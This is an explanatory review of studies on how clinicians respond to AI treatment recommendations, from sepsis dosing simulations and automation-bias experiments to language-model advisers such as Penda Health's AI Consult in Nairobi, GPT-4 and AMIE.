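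The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves, without a real AI, but told the physicians that the system had performed well on past records and that nobody had yet tested it prospectively. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, for a total of 228 trials. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses of fluid, noradrenaline or both. One would have sharply raised the vasopressor dose of a patient with leaking, infected heart valves and high blood pressure. The first recommendation was always safe, so that physicians would begin with some trust in the system.

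| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 152 | 76 |
| Physician would stop the AI's doses (95% CI) | 29% (21 to 37) | 83% (75 to 91) |
| Physician wanted senior help after seeing the advice | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid dose (ml/h) | 80 | 40 |
| Average change in noradrenaline dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Physicians would have stopped 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations (83%) and let 13 through. Festor and colleagues also report a rate of 92%, which counts requests for senior help as catches and leaves six recommendations uncaught. But no senior colleague came to the bedside. Physicians had asked for help in 40% of trials before they saw any advice, so many of the requests were probably about a difficult patient and had little to do with the AI. If the seniors had missed unsafe doses as often as the participants did, the rate would be about 90%.

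Junior physicians, with less than five years in intensive care, stopped unsafe advice about as often as senior ones (79% and 83%) but asked for help much more often (in 70% of trials, compared with 28%).

Physicians changed their prescriptions in 105 of the 228 trials (46%) after seeing the advice. Festor and colleagues suggest that unsafe advice had less influence because it was so far from normal practice. That fits the fluid doses, but noradrenaline doses moved eight times as far after unsafe advice as after safe advice. To compare recommendations at different distances from a physician's first choice, the researchers used the formula

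influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (AI's dose − first dose)

A physician who starts at 0.10 µg/kg/min, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18 has an influence score of 0.2, because the dose moved 20% of the way to the recommendation. These scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. A physician can therefore refuse a dangerous dose and still move towards it, and a hospital that logged only refusals would miss this. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be the ones who asked for help.

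In one of each physician's two unsafe trials, the nurse then tried three times, following a script, to change the physician's mind about stopping the AI. Thirty-six of the 38 physicians kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had stopped an unsafe recommendation but then accepted it. If these two count as misses, physicians stopped 80% of the unsafe recommendations.

Physicians could do worse on real wards. In the simulation, they had no time pressure and no other patients, and a researcher asked them every time whether they would stop the AI, which is a reminder to check. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme doses may have made unsafe advice easier to catch. But other features made the task harder than usual. Intensive care physicians normally set a blood pressure target and leave the nurse to adjust the dose, and they can watch how a patient responds before deciding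 again.

### Telling better advice from dangerous advice

The physicians could recognise most of the unsafe doses because these were far from what a physician would normally give. Strange advice and dangerous advice were largely the same in the simulation, because the researchers had designed the unsafe doses to seem inappropriate to most clinicians, and independent specialists had confirmed that they did.

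A system can improve on current practice only when it recommends something the physician would not have done anyway. The AI Clinician, for example, recommended vasopressors much more often than doctors had given them. If its policy was better, many of its most valuable recommendations would have looked wrong to the doctor at the bedside. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma." The advice leads to better results on average but is occasionally bad, and the physician cannot tell when.

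Suppose a system recommends 100 surprising doses, of which 80 would help the patient and 20 would do harm. A physician who refuses them all avoids the 20 harms but loses the 80 benefits, so the hospital might as well not have the system. A physician who accepts them all gets both. To do better, the physician needs information that distinguishes the helpful doses from the harmful ones. Disagreement with the system doesn't provide it, because the physician disagrees with all 100 doses. Sometimes the physician will have such information, such as a heart problem missing from the database. In sepsis there will often be none, because nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient.

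This also makes it hard to interpret the 29% of safe recommendations that physicians stopped. The physicians may have been sensibly cautious, or they may have rejected doses that would have been better for the patient than their own. The simulation cannot show which, because the patient was a mannequin with no outcome to measure, and "safe" meant only that experts found the dose acceptable.

### How many unsafe doses would get through

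The harm from a 17% miss rate depends on how often the system gives unsafe advice. In the simulation, a third of its recommendations were unsafe, far more than any hospital would tolerate. The table applies the simulation's rates (17% of unsafe doses missed and 29% of safe doses stopped) to 10,000 recommendations. A unit with 20 patients and a new recommendation for each patient every four hours would produce that many in about 12 weeks.

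| Share of advice that is unsafe | Unsafe doses | Unsafe doses missed | Safe doses stopped | Share of stopped doses that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 3,333 | 567 | 1,933 | 59% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 170 | 2,610 | 24% |
| 1% | 100 | 17 | 2,871 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 2 | 2,897 | 0.3% |

If 1% of the advice is unsafe, physicians miss more than one dangerous dose a week. Halving their miss rate would reduce the 17 missed doses to between eight and nine, while cutting unsafe advice to a tenth would reduce them to about two. Developers can therefore probably do more for safety than the physicians who supervise the system.

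These rates would probably not stay fixed. When 1% of advice is unsafe, 97 of every 100 doses that a physician stops are safe (last column), and a physician who keeps stopping safe doses may well begin to let more doses through. The share of unsafe doses missed would then rise above 17%. The simulation could not test this because each physician saw only six recommendations, two of them alarming.

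### Automation bias in treatment decisions

Experiments with written cases have tested more clinicians on less obvious errors. Wrong advice generally made their treatment decisions worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and who is accountable. It describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

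In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as a best choice (1), fair (0.5) or poor (0). Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice. Correct advice raised the score to 0.384, a difference that could be due to chance, and incorrect advice lowered it to 0.299. The simulated system recommended a best choice two-thirds of the time, so clinicians who always followed it would have scored 0.667. The clinicians in the study ignored most of its good advice and scored 0.356 with its help, about the same as without it.

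*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar loss among 259 hospital clinicians. The clinicians decided whether patients with acute respiratory failure needed antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, which treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease respectively. For conditions that the AI got wrong, 62% of treatment decisions were correct when clinicians worked alone and 50% when they saw its prediction. The wrong predictions led them to give unnecessary treatments and to leave out necessary ones.

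Doctors may not notice that a system is faulty even after watching what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with 105 physicians who treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as not very sensitive. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the labels were meaningless. The physicians learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered, but they still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They later rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, averaging 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct answer was 50 for both.

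Acting on the label helped to hide the error. At those rates, a physician would see about 19 treated patients recover in the first group and about 12 in the second, because fewer patients in the second group had received the drug. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still rated it at 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other. They had no knowledge of the disease to check the labels against, so it was reasonable to trust the labels at first. In practice, doctors would have much more information, but outcomes would also arrive later and have many more causes.

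Clinicians often say they are wary of AI. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care staff for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, and 79% agreed that overreliance on AI could endanger patients. Three-quarters would trust AI for a stable ward patient, but only 44% for a critically ill one. In the experiment *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, physicians were also more doubtful about a system that advised on prescriptions than one that advised on referrals.

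People with such doubts may still accept bad advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) describes a pilot study of 59 nurses and nine physicians. Participants gave incorrect recommendations lower trust ratings than correct ones, but still accepted half of the incorrect ones, even though they lost points for each mistake and learned the right answer after every case.

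Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging results in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They gave 228 US critical care physicians advice from a real model, trained on hospital records, about sepsis cases chosen for their difficulty. A panel of five specialists had rated every available treatment. Physicians chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time without advice and 56.3% of the time when they saw a single recommendation. Following the recommendation in every case would have led to a top-rated treatment only 31.8% of the time.

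The physicians achieved this partly by adapting the advice. When the recommendation was poor, many chose a neighbouring plan, for instance keeping the suggested amount of fluid but changing the vasopressor. Neighbouring plans were top-rated much more often than plans further away. One participant wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient". The improvement over physicians without advice could still be due to chance (p = 0.077). The physicians also showed some automation bias. They chose the exact plan the model recommended 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who had not seen it, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

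The same paper gives a reason to expect bad advice where it is hardest to recognise. Using the records of 6,928 other patients, importance sampling estimated a higher value for the model's policy than for the doctors' own, but this advantage disappeared among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. Physicians are also least certain about such patients. The Imperial simulation used extreme doses, so it did not test how well physicians detect errors of this kind.

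### Whether explanations help

An explanation should in principle let a physician see that a recommendation rests on a bad reason. The Imperial screen offered four explanations at once:

- how much higher the recommended dose's Q value was than those of the alternatives
- the predicted change in short-term mortality
- the five patient measurements that had contributed most
- the three past cases with most influence on the system's training

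Physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of the 38. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, counted fixations, or moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The AI screen received an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the additional fixations were on the recommended doses. The explanations received 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that was not statistically significant. Physicians also did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin significantly more often after unsafe advice, so they do not seem to have investigated what had gone wrong.

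The study had so few participants that it could have missed a real increase in attention to the explanations. Gaze is also an imperfect measure of thought, since a physician might need only one glance to recognize an absurd reason. Physicians rated the explanations as fairly useful, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but these ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at them. Hospitals should be cautious about choosing an explanation because doctors say they like it.

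An earlier experiment on the same prescribing task found that explaining the AI's advice made no noticeable difference to how much it changed doctors' doses. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) showed 86 intensive care doctors 16 written cases each. Doctors who saw an AI recommendation gave fluid doses that differed by 90 ml/h on average from those of doctors who saw no advice on the same patients. The difference was 85 ml/h when the recommendation came with a list of the measurements behind it. For vasopressors, the difference was 0.05 µg/kg/min with or without the list. The experiment did not include deliberately unsafe doses, so it cannot show whether explanations help doctors catch errors.

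Some of the doctors complained that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. The advice may have been bad, or the system may have found a real pattern that doctors had never noticed. An explanation that follows familiar medical reasoning is more persuasive, but the most novel recommendations may have no such explanation.

Jacobs and colleagues tested explanations alongside wrong advice. Clinicians scored 0.357 without advice, but significantly lower, at 0.262, when they saw an incorrect antidepressant recommendation with a list of the patient features behind it. When the incorrect recommendation came with general prescribing rules as the explanation, they scored 0.327, and with no explanation they scored 0.298. The differences between types of explanation were too small to establish that the feature list was the worst, but clinicians scored lower with each type than they did without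 advice. A plausible list of reasons may make a bad recommendation seem well considered.

### Deciding first, calling a senior and admitting uncertainty

Another common proposal is for physicians to record their own decision before seeing the AI's. Every physician in the Imperial simulation did this, and they still let through 17% of unsafe doses and changed their prescriptions in nearly half of trials. No group saw the advice first, so the rule may have helped, but it was not sufficient.

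Direct comparisons of forming an opinion before or after consulting an AI come from diagnosis and are not very encouraging. In the trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who consulted an AI before forming an opinion scored 85% and those who consulted it afterwards scored 82%, but the difference was not significant. In a small study, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who made their own diagnosis first ended up agreeing with the AI more closely than those who worked alongside it. Recording a decision first does seem to reassure patients. In one experiment in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's dislike of diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician had assessed the patient independently first.

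The evidence for calling a senior colleague is the rise from 83% to 92% in the Imperial simulation. That rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.08) and depends on the assumption that the senior would refuse the dose. Asking for help also had no drawback in the simulation. If physicians on a 20-patient unit asked after 36% of recommendations, as they did when the advice was safe, the senior would receive more than 40 calls a day. In practice, doctors would have to ask less often, and might not ask about the right cases. The senior would probably be a better check if the junior described the patient before mentioning the AI's dose, though none of these studies tested this.

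When a prediction is uncertain, a system could also warn physicians or withhold the prediction. Jabbour and colleagues tested the second option under very favourable conditions. They knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction and tell the clinician that the model was deferring to them. In those cases, clinicians' treatment decisions were 55% accurate, compared with 50% for clinicians who saw the wrong predictions and 62% for clinicians working alone.

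| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | AI declines to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Necessary treatment left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Having the AI decline to answer prevented the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra undertreatment. Some clinicians may have assumed that a patient did not have a condition when the AI declined to answer about it, even though they had ticked a box to confirm that declining did not mean this. Undertreatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support software in practice and by only 2 points among those who had, so training might help. However, the two groups also differed in age and profession. A real system would also sometimes fail to detect its own errors.

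Uncertainty may be more useful when it suggests an action. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) asked 25 trainee intensive care specialists to think aloud as they treated difficult sepsis cases with different kinds of AI information. When the software estimated about a 50% chance that a patient would need vasopressors, one trainee decided to give a small amount of fluid quickly and see how the patient responded.

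## Language models as treatment advisers: Kenyan clinics and controlled trials

The sepsis and insulin systems each learned doses for one condition from the records of patients who had it. Developers instead train a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. When a clinician enters a patient's details, the model generates a reply that this training makes likely. Developers can also put a clinic's guidelines into the *prompt*, the instructions and background that the model receives with each case. They do not fit a policy to patient outcomes at any stage, so the recommendation is not based on a reward or Q value.

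A single language model can advise on a cough, a rash and high blood pressure. When it relies on guidelines, it also avoids some of the confounding in hospital records, because guidelines draw on randomised trials where these exist. For example, it could recommend immunotherapy before tablets for melanoma because its training text or prompt reports the trial by Atkins and colleagues, and it would not have to estimate the value of each treatment sequence itself.

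Language models are weaker advisers where no text gives the answer. Guidelines list standard antibiotic doses, but they can't specify the best noradrenaline dose for a particular patient over the next hour. Follow-up visits are also difficult because a model retains nothing about a patient between visits unless other software stores the details and supplies them again. The model can describe how today's drug might limit next month's choices, but it bases that description on text, not on a calculation that works backward from patients' outcomes.

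### AI Consult in Nairobi

The largest test of this kind of advice in ordinary care took place at Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that Penda built into its electronic record using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

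Each time a clinician finishes a field in the record, such as the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the medicines, AI Consult sends the notes so far to the model. The reply takes about three seconds and has one of three colours. A green tick requires no action. A yellow bell is an alert that the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up flags a safety-critical problem, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing. The clinician can then change the decision or leave it as it was, and so keeps final authority.

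Penda arrived at this design after others had failed. Clinicians had to click a button to use an earlier version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda also tried checking the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits on five-point scales. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the main period, which began on 1 March, and its error rates are derived from the relative reductions and numbers needed to treat in the paper.

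| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

Treatment errors fell by about 7 in every 100 visits. Korom and colleagues project that this would mean nearly 29,000 fewer visits with treatment errors each year across Penda. The raters still found an error in about half of the treatment plans made with the tool. Their standard was demanding, and two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error.

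The raters also saw only the clinicians' notes. If a clinician told a mother when to bring her child back but did not record it, the raters could count this as a treatment error. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study a typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care, and the large fall in history-taking errors fits this explanation. When two OpenAI models rated the visits instead of the physicians, the measured fall in treatment errors was larger, at about 20%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this could be because a language model had also guided the notes. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physician raters.

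### Getting clinicians to respond

In the first month, AI Consult had no clear effect on treatment errors (a 4% reduction, 95% CI −3 to 11). Penda found out why by also running the tool silently for the comparison group, recording alerts that those clinicians never saw. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with at least one red alert unresolved. Clinicians who could see the alerts often missed them or left their decisions unchanged.

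Penda made the software faster and began to promote it. Some staff at each clinic coached their colleagues, and managers sent clinicians their rate of unresolved red alerts and their rank among their peers. The overall rate fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it. Clinicians also began to make fewer decisions that triggered alerts. The share of visits in which any first check was red fell from 45% to 35% with the tool but did not fall in the comparison group, which suggests that clinicians were learning from the tool.

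This campaign complicates the claim that clinicians still made the decisions. They could reject any alert, but their managers were counting how often they did. Such pressure is useful when the alerts are right, and the colours did correspond to the physicians' ratings. These physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended in red for treatment, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green. The 34% figure also means that a clinician who treats a green tick as approval would overlook many errors.

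The study did not show that patients fared better with the tool. When Penda telephoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (p = 0.23). Only about 39% of patients responded. Their reports may also be a poor measure of good prescribing, because patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), possibly because some wanted an antibiotic they did not need.

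Penda's safety reports included two deaths that its reviewers thought the tool might have prevented. A young adult with chest pain saw a clinician in the comparison group, who was therefore not shown the red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. An infant with low blood oxygen saw a clinician who had the tool. The alerts recommended oxygen, but this was early in the rollout and the clinician may not have seen them. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm, though in one case it failed to flag a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

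Korom told TIME that the findings had changed the standard of care Penda expects, adding, "We probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this."

### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

A second trial began four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group the clinician was in. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but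 had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio, however, favoured AI Consult (0.77, 95% CI 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 90 patients in the AI group and 585 in the comparison group, while another had 1,088 and 401. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, the raw percentages mix the effect of the tool with the effect of the clinic. The adjusted result corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

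The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. That was optimistic for a tool that only advises, in clinics where treatment already rarely fails. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on serious events such as death. A smaller trial could easily miss rare benefits. In a report by Michigan Public (2026), a Nairobi clinical officer says the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. One such case could matter more than many slightly better prescriptions, but it would barely change the trial's result.

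The trial confirmed that documented care improved. The odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.7 times as high with the tool. Correct use of antibiotics did not change noticeably, but that comparison included only a few hundred patients. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents a patient, while the language model cost 4 cents.

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases. The concern in the Imperial simulation was that physicians would accept dangerous doses, but clinicians at Penda more often failed to act on good advice.

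This may be one reason why better advice did not produce a measurable benefit. Unlike the main period of the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. Many of the comparison clinicians had probably also used AI Consult in that study, and if they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would shrink. Many of the corrected errors may also not have mattered much, because most coughs and fevers get better even when the treatment plan is imperfect.

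### GPT-4 and decisions without one right answer

At Penda, the language model checked decisions that clinicians had already made. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tested the effect of letting physicians consult one freely. They randomised 92 US physicians to use either GPT-4 and their usual references or the usual references alone. Each physician had an hour to work through up to five written cases based on real patients. Information arrived in stages, and physicians could not go back and change earlier answers.

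The cases concerned *management*, which covers treatment, further tests and follow-up, and often allows several reasonable choices. The paper's example is a hospital patient with a 2 cm nodule found by chance in the upper lung. An immediate biopsy may be best if the patient is unlikely to return, a later biopsy if follow-up is reliable, a scan if the patient wants to avoid an invasive procedure, and repeated imaging if the patient has a short life expectancy.

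To score such answers, a panel of five experts for each case agreed on a list of everything that deserved points, and wrong answers lost none. The preprint *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024) explains that a score of 40% is neither a pass nor a fail, because no physician would be expected to mention everything on the list.

Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% CI 2.7 to 10.2). Those with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. A scoring system like this favours long answers, and using a language model tends to make answers longer. After adjustment for length, the difference fell to 3.7 points (95% CI 0.7 to 6.7), so longer answers explain some of the gain but probably not all of it. Answers rated as having a high likelihood of harm were slightly more common with GPT-4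 (4.2% against 2.9%), and those with a medium likelihood slightly less common (8.5% against 11.4%), so there is no sign that decisions were safer with GPT-4.

GPT-4 working alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it. The comparison rests on only 25 answers from the model and has an interval of about 8 points either way, so it is weak evidence that physicians added nothing to its answers. The scoring also misses one way a physician might contribute, because it gives no points for deleting a dangerous suggestion from GPT-4's answer.

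The benefit may depend on the task. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* compares this trial with an earlier one in which 50 physicians worked on diagnoses. Access to GPT-4 made little difference in the earlier trial (76% with it, 74% without), but according to the review, differences in scoring or in how physicians used the model could explain the contrast.

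### AMIE: revising a plan over three visits

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a research system that talks to patients by text. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, extended it from diagnosis to treatment over several visits. It has two parts, both based on Google's Gemini models. One talks with the patient and keeps a running record of the patient's history, likely diagnoses and current plan, which carries over to the next visit. The other writes the plan.

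To write a plan, AMIE searches a library of 627 British clinical guidelines and selects about six that seem relevant. It writes four drafts using these guidelines, then merges the drafts into one plan that cites a guideline for each recommendation. This process gives AMIE a memory and a way to use new test results. But AMIE still selects treatments by reasoning from text, and it does not estimate which sequence of treatments gives patients the best outcomes.

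The researchers compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians in 100 scenarios. Trained actors played the patients and went through each scenario once with AMIE and once with a physician, without being told which was which. Each time, they had three text conversations a day or two apart, which represented visits over weeks or months. Three specialists rated every plan. The table shows the share of plans rated favourably, with AMIE's figure first.

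| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan appropriate | 95% / 72% | 96% / 80% | 98% / 81% |
| Treatments appropriate | 87% / 66% | 90% / 62% | 94% / 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% / 62% | 95% / 65% | 95% / 67% |

AMIE's largest advantage was in precision. Its plans named the antibiotic, the dose, how to give it and for how long, while physicians more often left these details out. In a real ward or clinic, ordering software would require physicians to enter them, so the advantage would probably be smaller.

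The test's standard for a good plan also favoured AMIE. Its designers built each scenario around two guidelines in the library and wrote a reference plan to match them. The physicians could consult the same library, but they worked in Canada and India and may not have known the British guidance well. Experienced doctors also depart from guidelines for good reasons, but they would get little credit for doing so in a scenario with a definitive answer.

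A more basic limitation for testing sequential decisions is that the scenarios fixed in advance how the patient would respond to treatment and what later tests would show, so a better plan at the first visit could not produce a healthier patient at the second. The study tested whether AMIE could revise a plan sensibly when given new information, but not whether its earlier choices left patients better off later, which is what the Q recursion tries to estimate.

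Liévin and colleagues separately tested drug knowledge with 600 multiple-choice questions based on US and British drug references. On the harder questions, AMIE answered 57.9% correctly when it could look up the references, and physicians who had the relevant drug label answered 47.8% correctly. On the easier ones, the scores were 73.8% and 67.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers deliberately kept questions that Gemini got wrong without the label, so these scores probably understate how well AMIE or a physician would handle everyday prescriptions.

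AMIE used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an old model by the time the paper appeared in June 2026. In automated tests with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, much of what AMIE adds to the model to conduct the conversation brought little or no improvement. Liévin and colleagues conclude that AMIE is not ready for clinical care and must first be studied with patients.

No physician checked AMIE's plans in this experiment. Google has also tested, in simulated consultations, a version that interviews the patient and drafts a plan but holds back individual advice until a physician approves it. By contrast, the Doctronic system in Utah can renew some prescriptions itself. Precise plans should be easier to check, because a physician can compare a named dose with a drug reference, but they are also easier to approve unread. At the third visit, specialists found significant errors in only 2% of AMIE's plans, so a physician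 reviewing plans of that quality would rarely find one and might well stop looking closely.

### Why agreement with physicians does not measure benefit

By 2026, newer language models could match or exceed physicians on difficult written cases, according to research cited by Zakynthinos, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure*. For their own study, they gave details from the records of 100 patients treated for acute heart failure at an Athens hospital to the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, to DeepSeek, and to a system that retrieved European heart guidelines. They compared the systems' recommendations with the hospital doctors' decisions.

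For beta-blockers, which slow the heart and protect it over the long term, free ChatGPT agreed with the doctors in 90 of 100 cases. That sounds impressive, but the doctors had recommended the drug for 91 patients. The published figures are enough to reconstruct the individual decisions:

| | ChatGPT recommended it | ChatGPT did not |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors recommended it | 90 | 1 |
| Doctors did not | 9 | 0 |

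ChatGPT recommended a beta-blocker for all nine patients from whom the doctors withheld it. A program that recommended the drug to every patient, without any information about them, would have agreed with the doctors 91 times.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

The doctors recommended the drug 91% of the time and ChatGPT 99% of the time, so they would agree by chance in about 90.2% of cases (0.91 × 0.99 + 0.09 × 0.01). They actually agreed in 90.0%, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.902) ÷ 0.098, or about −0.02, which means no agreement beyond chance. DeepSeek agreed with the doctors less often, in 79 cases, but had a higher kappa of 0.12.

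A high kappa would not show that the advice was good either. Suppose there are two possible treatments and doctors choose the better one for 80 of 100 patients. A system that copies them agrees every time but helps nobody, while one that always chooses the better treatment agrees 80% of the time and helps the other 20 patients. A system that departs from the doctors in 20 cases where they were right also agrees 80% of the time, but it harms 20 patients. To tell the last two systems apart, researchers need to know how patients would have fared under each treatment. Zakynthinos and colleagues accept that their figures measure similarity to routine care, not accuracy.

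The language models and doctors differed more over when to start a drug than over which drug to choose. The doctors typically started SGLT2 inhibitors, a newer class of heart failure drug, on the second day, while the paid version of ChatGPT recommended starting them on the fourth. The guideline system's timing was close to the doctors'. Whether a patient is stable enough to start a drug on a given day depends on signs at the bedside, but the models had only a written summary.

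The free and paid versions of ChatGPT also differed, although the paper lists the same model, GPT-5.5 Instant, for both. On SGLT2 inhibitors, the free version agreed with the doctors in 81 cases and the paid version in 66. Some of this difference may be random variation in the model's replies. A hospital evaluating such advice therefore has to find out how often the model would give each possible answer, which a single reply per patient does not show.

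### Choosing sepsis doses with a language model

Off-policy evaluation, the method used to score the AI Clinician on past records, requires the probability that a policy would give each dose. Ordinary free-text advice doesn't provide this probability. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) proposes R-LLMC, a system for sepsis treatment that obtains it by restricting what the language model can write.

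Every four hours, the model receives labelled readings such as heart rate, blood pressure and lactate. It can answer only with a vasopressor level from 0 to 4 and a fluid level from 0 to 4, the same 25 combinations that the AI Clinician used. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, so the researchers can read off the probability of each level. If vasopressor level 1 has a probability of 0.5, and fluid level 2 has a probability of 0.4 given that vasopressor level, the combination has a probability of 0.2.

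The researchers trained the language model to imitate doctors' past choices, so it suggests plausible doses but not better ones. A separate numerical model, the critic, learns from the records to estimate how each dose affects the patient's eventual outcome. R-LLMC draws several candidate doses from the language model and selects the one the critic scores highest, favoring doses on which the critic's two estimates agree.

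The number of candidates controls how far the system can move away from ordinary practice. If the critic's favourite dose has probability *p* under the language model, and we leave aside the preference for agreement, the chance of selecting it from *N* candidates is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A dose that the language model would choose 10% of the time has a 34% chance of selection with four candidates and an 81% chance with 16. A dose it would choose once in a thousand times has only a 1.6% chance with 16 candidates. This limits the strange advice that Gottesman and colleagues found when an algorithm could select any dose with a high estimated value. It does not remove the problem, because the language model can give a reasonable probability to a dose that doctors never gave to patients in that condition.

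For Boston patients kept out of the training data, the researchers estimated that the value of R-LLMC's policy was 0.214 higher than the doctors' on the study's reward scale (95% CI 0.091 to 0.300). Their *doubly robust* estimate combines importance sampling with a model's predictions of the outcome and can remain accurate if one of the two is wrong. It cannot correct for reasons for treatment that nobody recorded. R-LLMC also still uses four-hour steps, which can hide a sudden fall in blood pressure.

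Pei and colleagues compared the system with other versions of it and traced the improvement to the selection step. The knowledge about outcomes therefore comes from the critic, a conventional reinforcement learning component, while the language model mainly supplies plausible candidates and a readable form for the patient's data.

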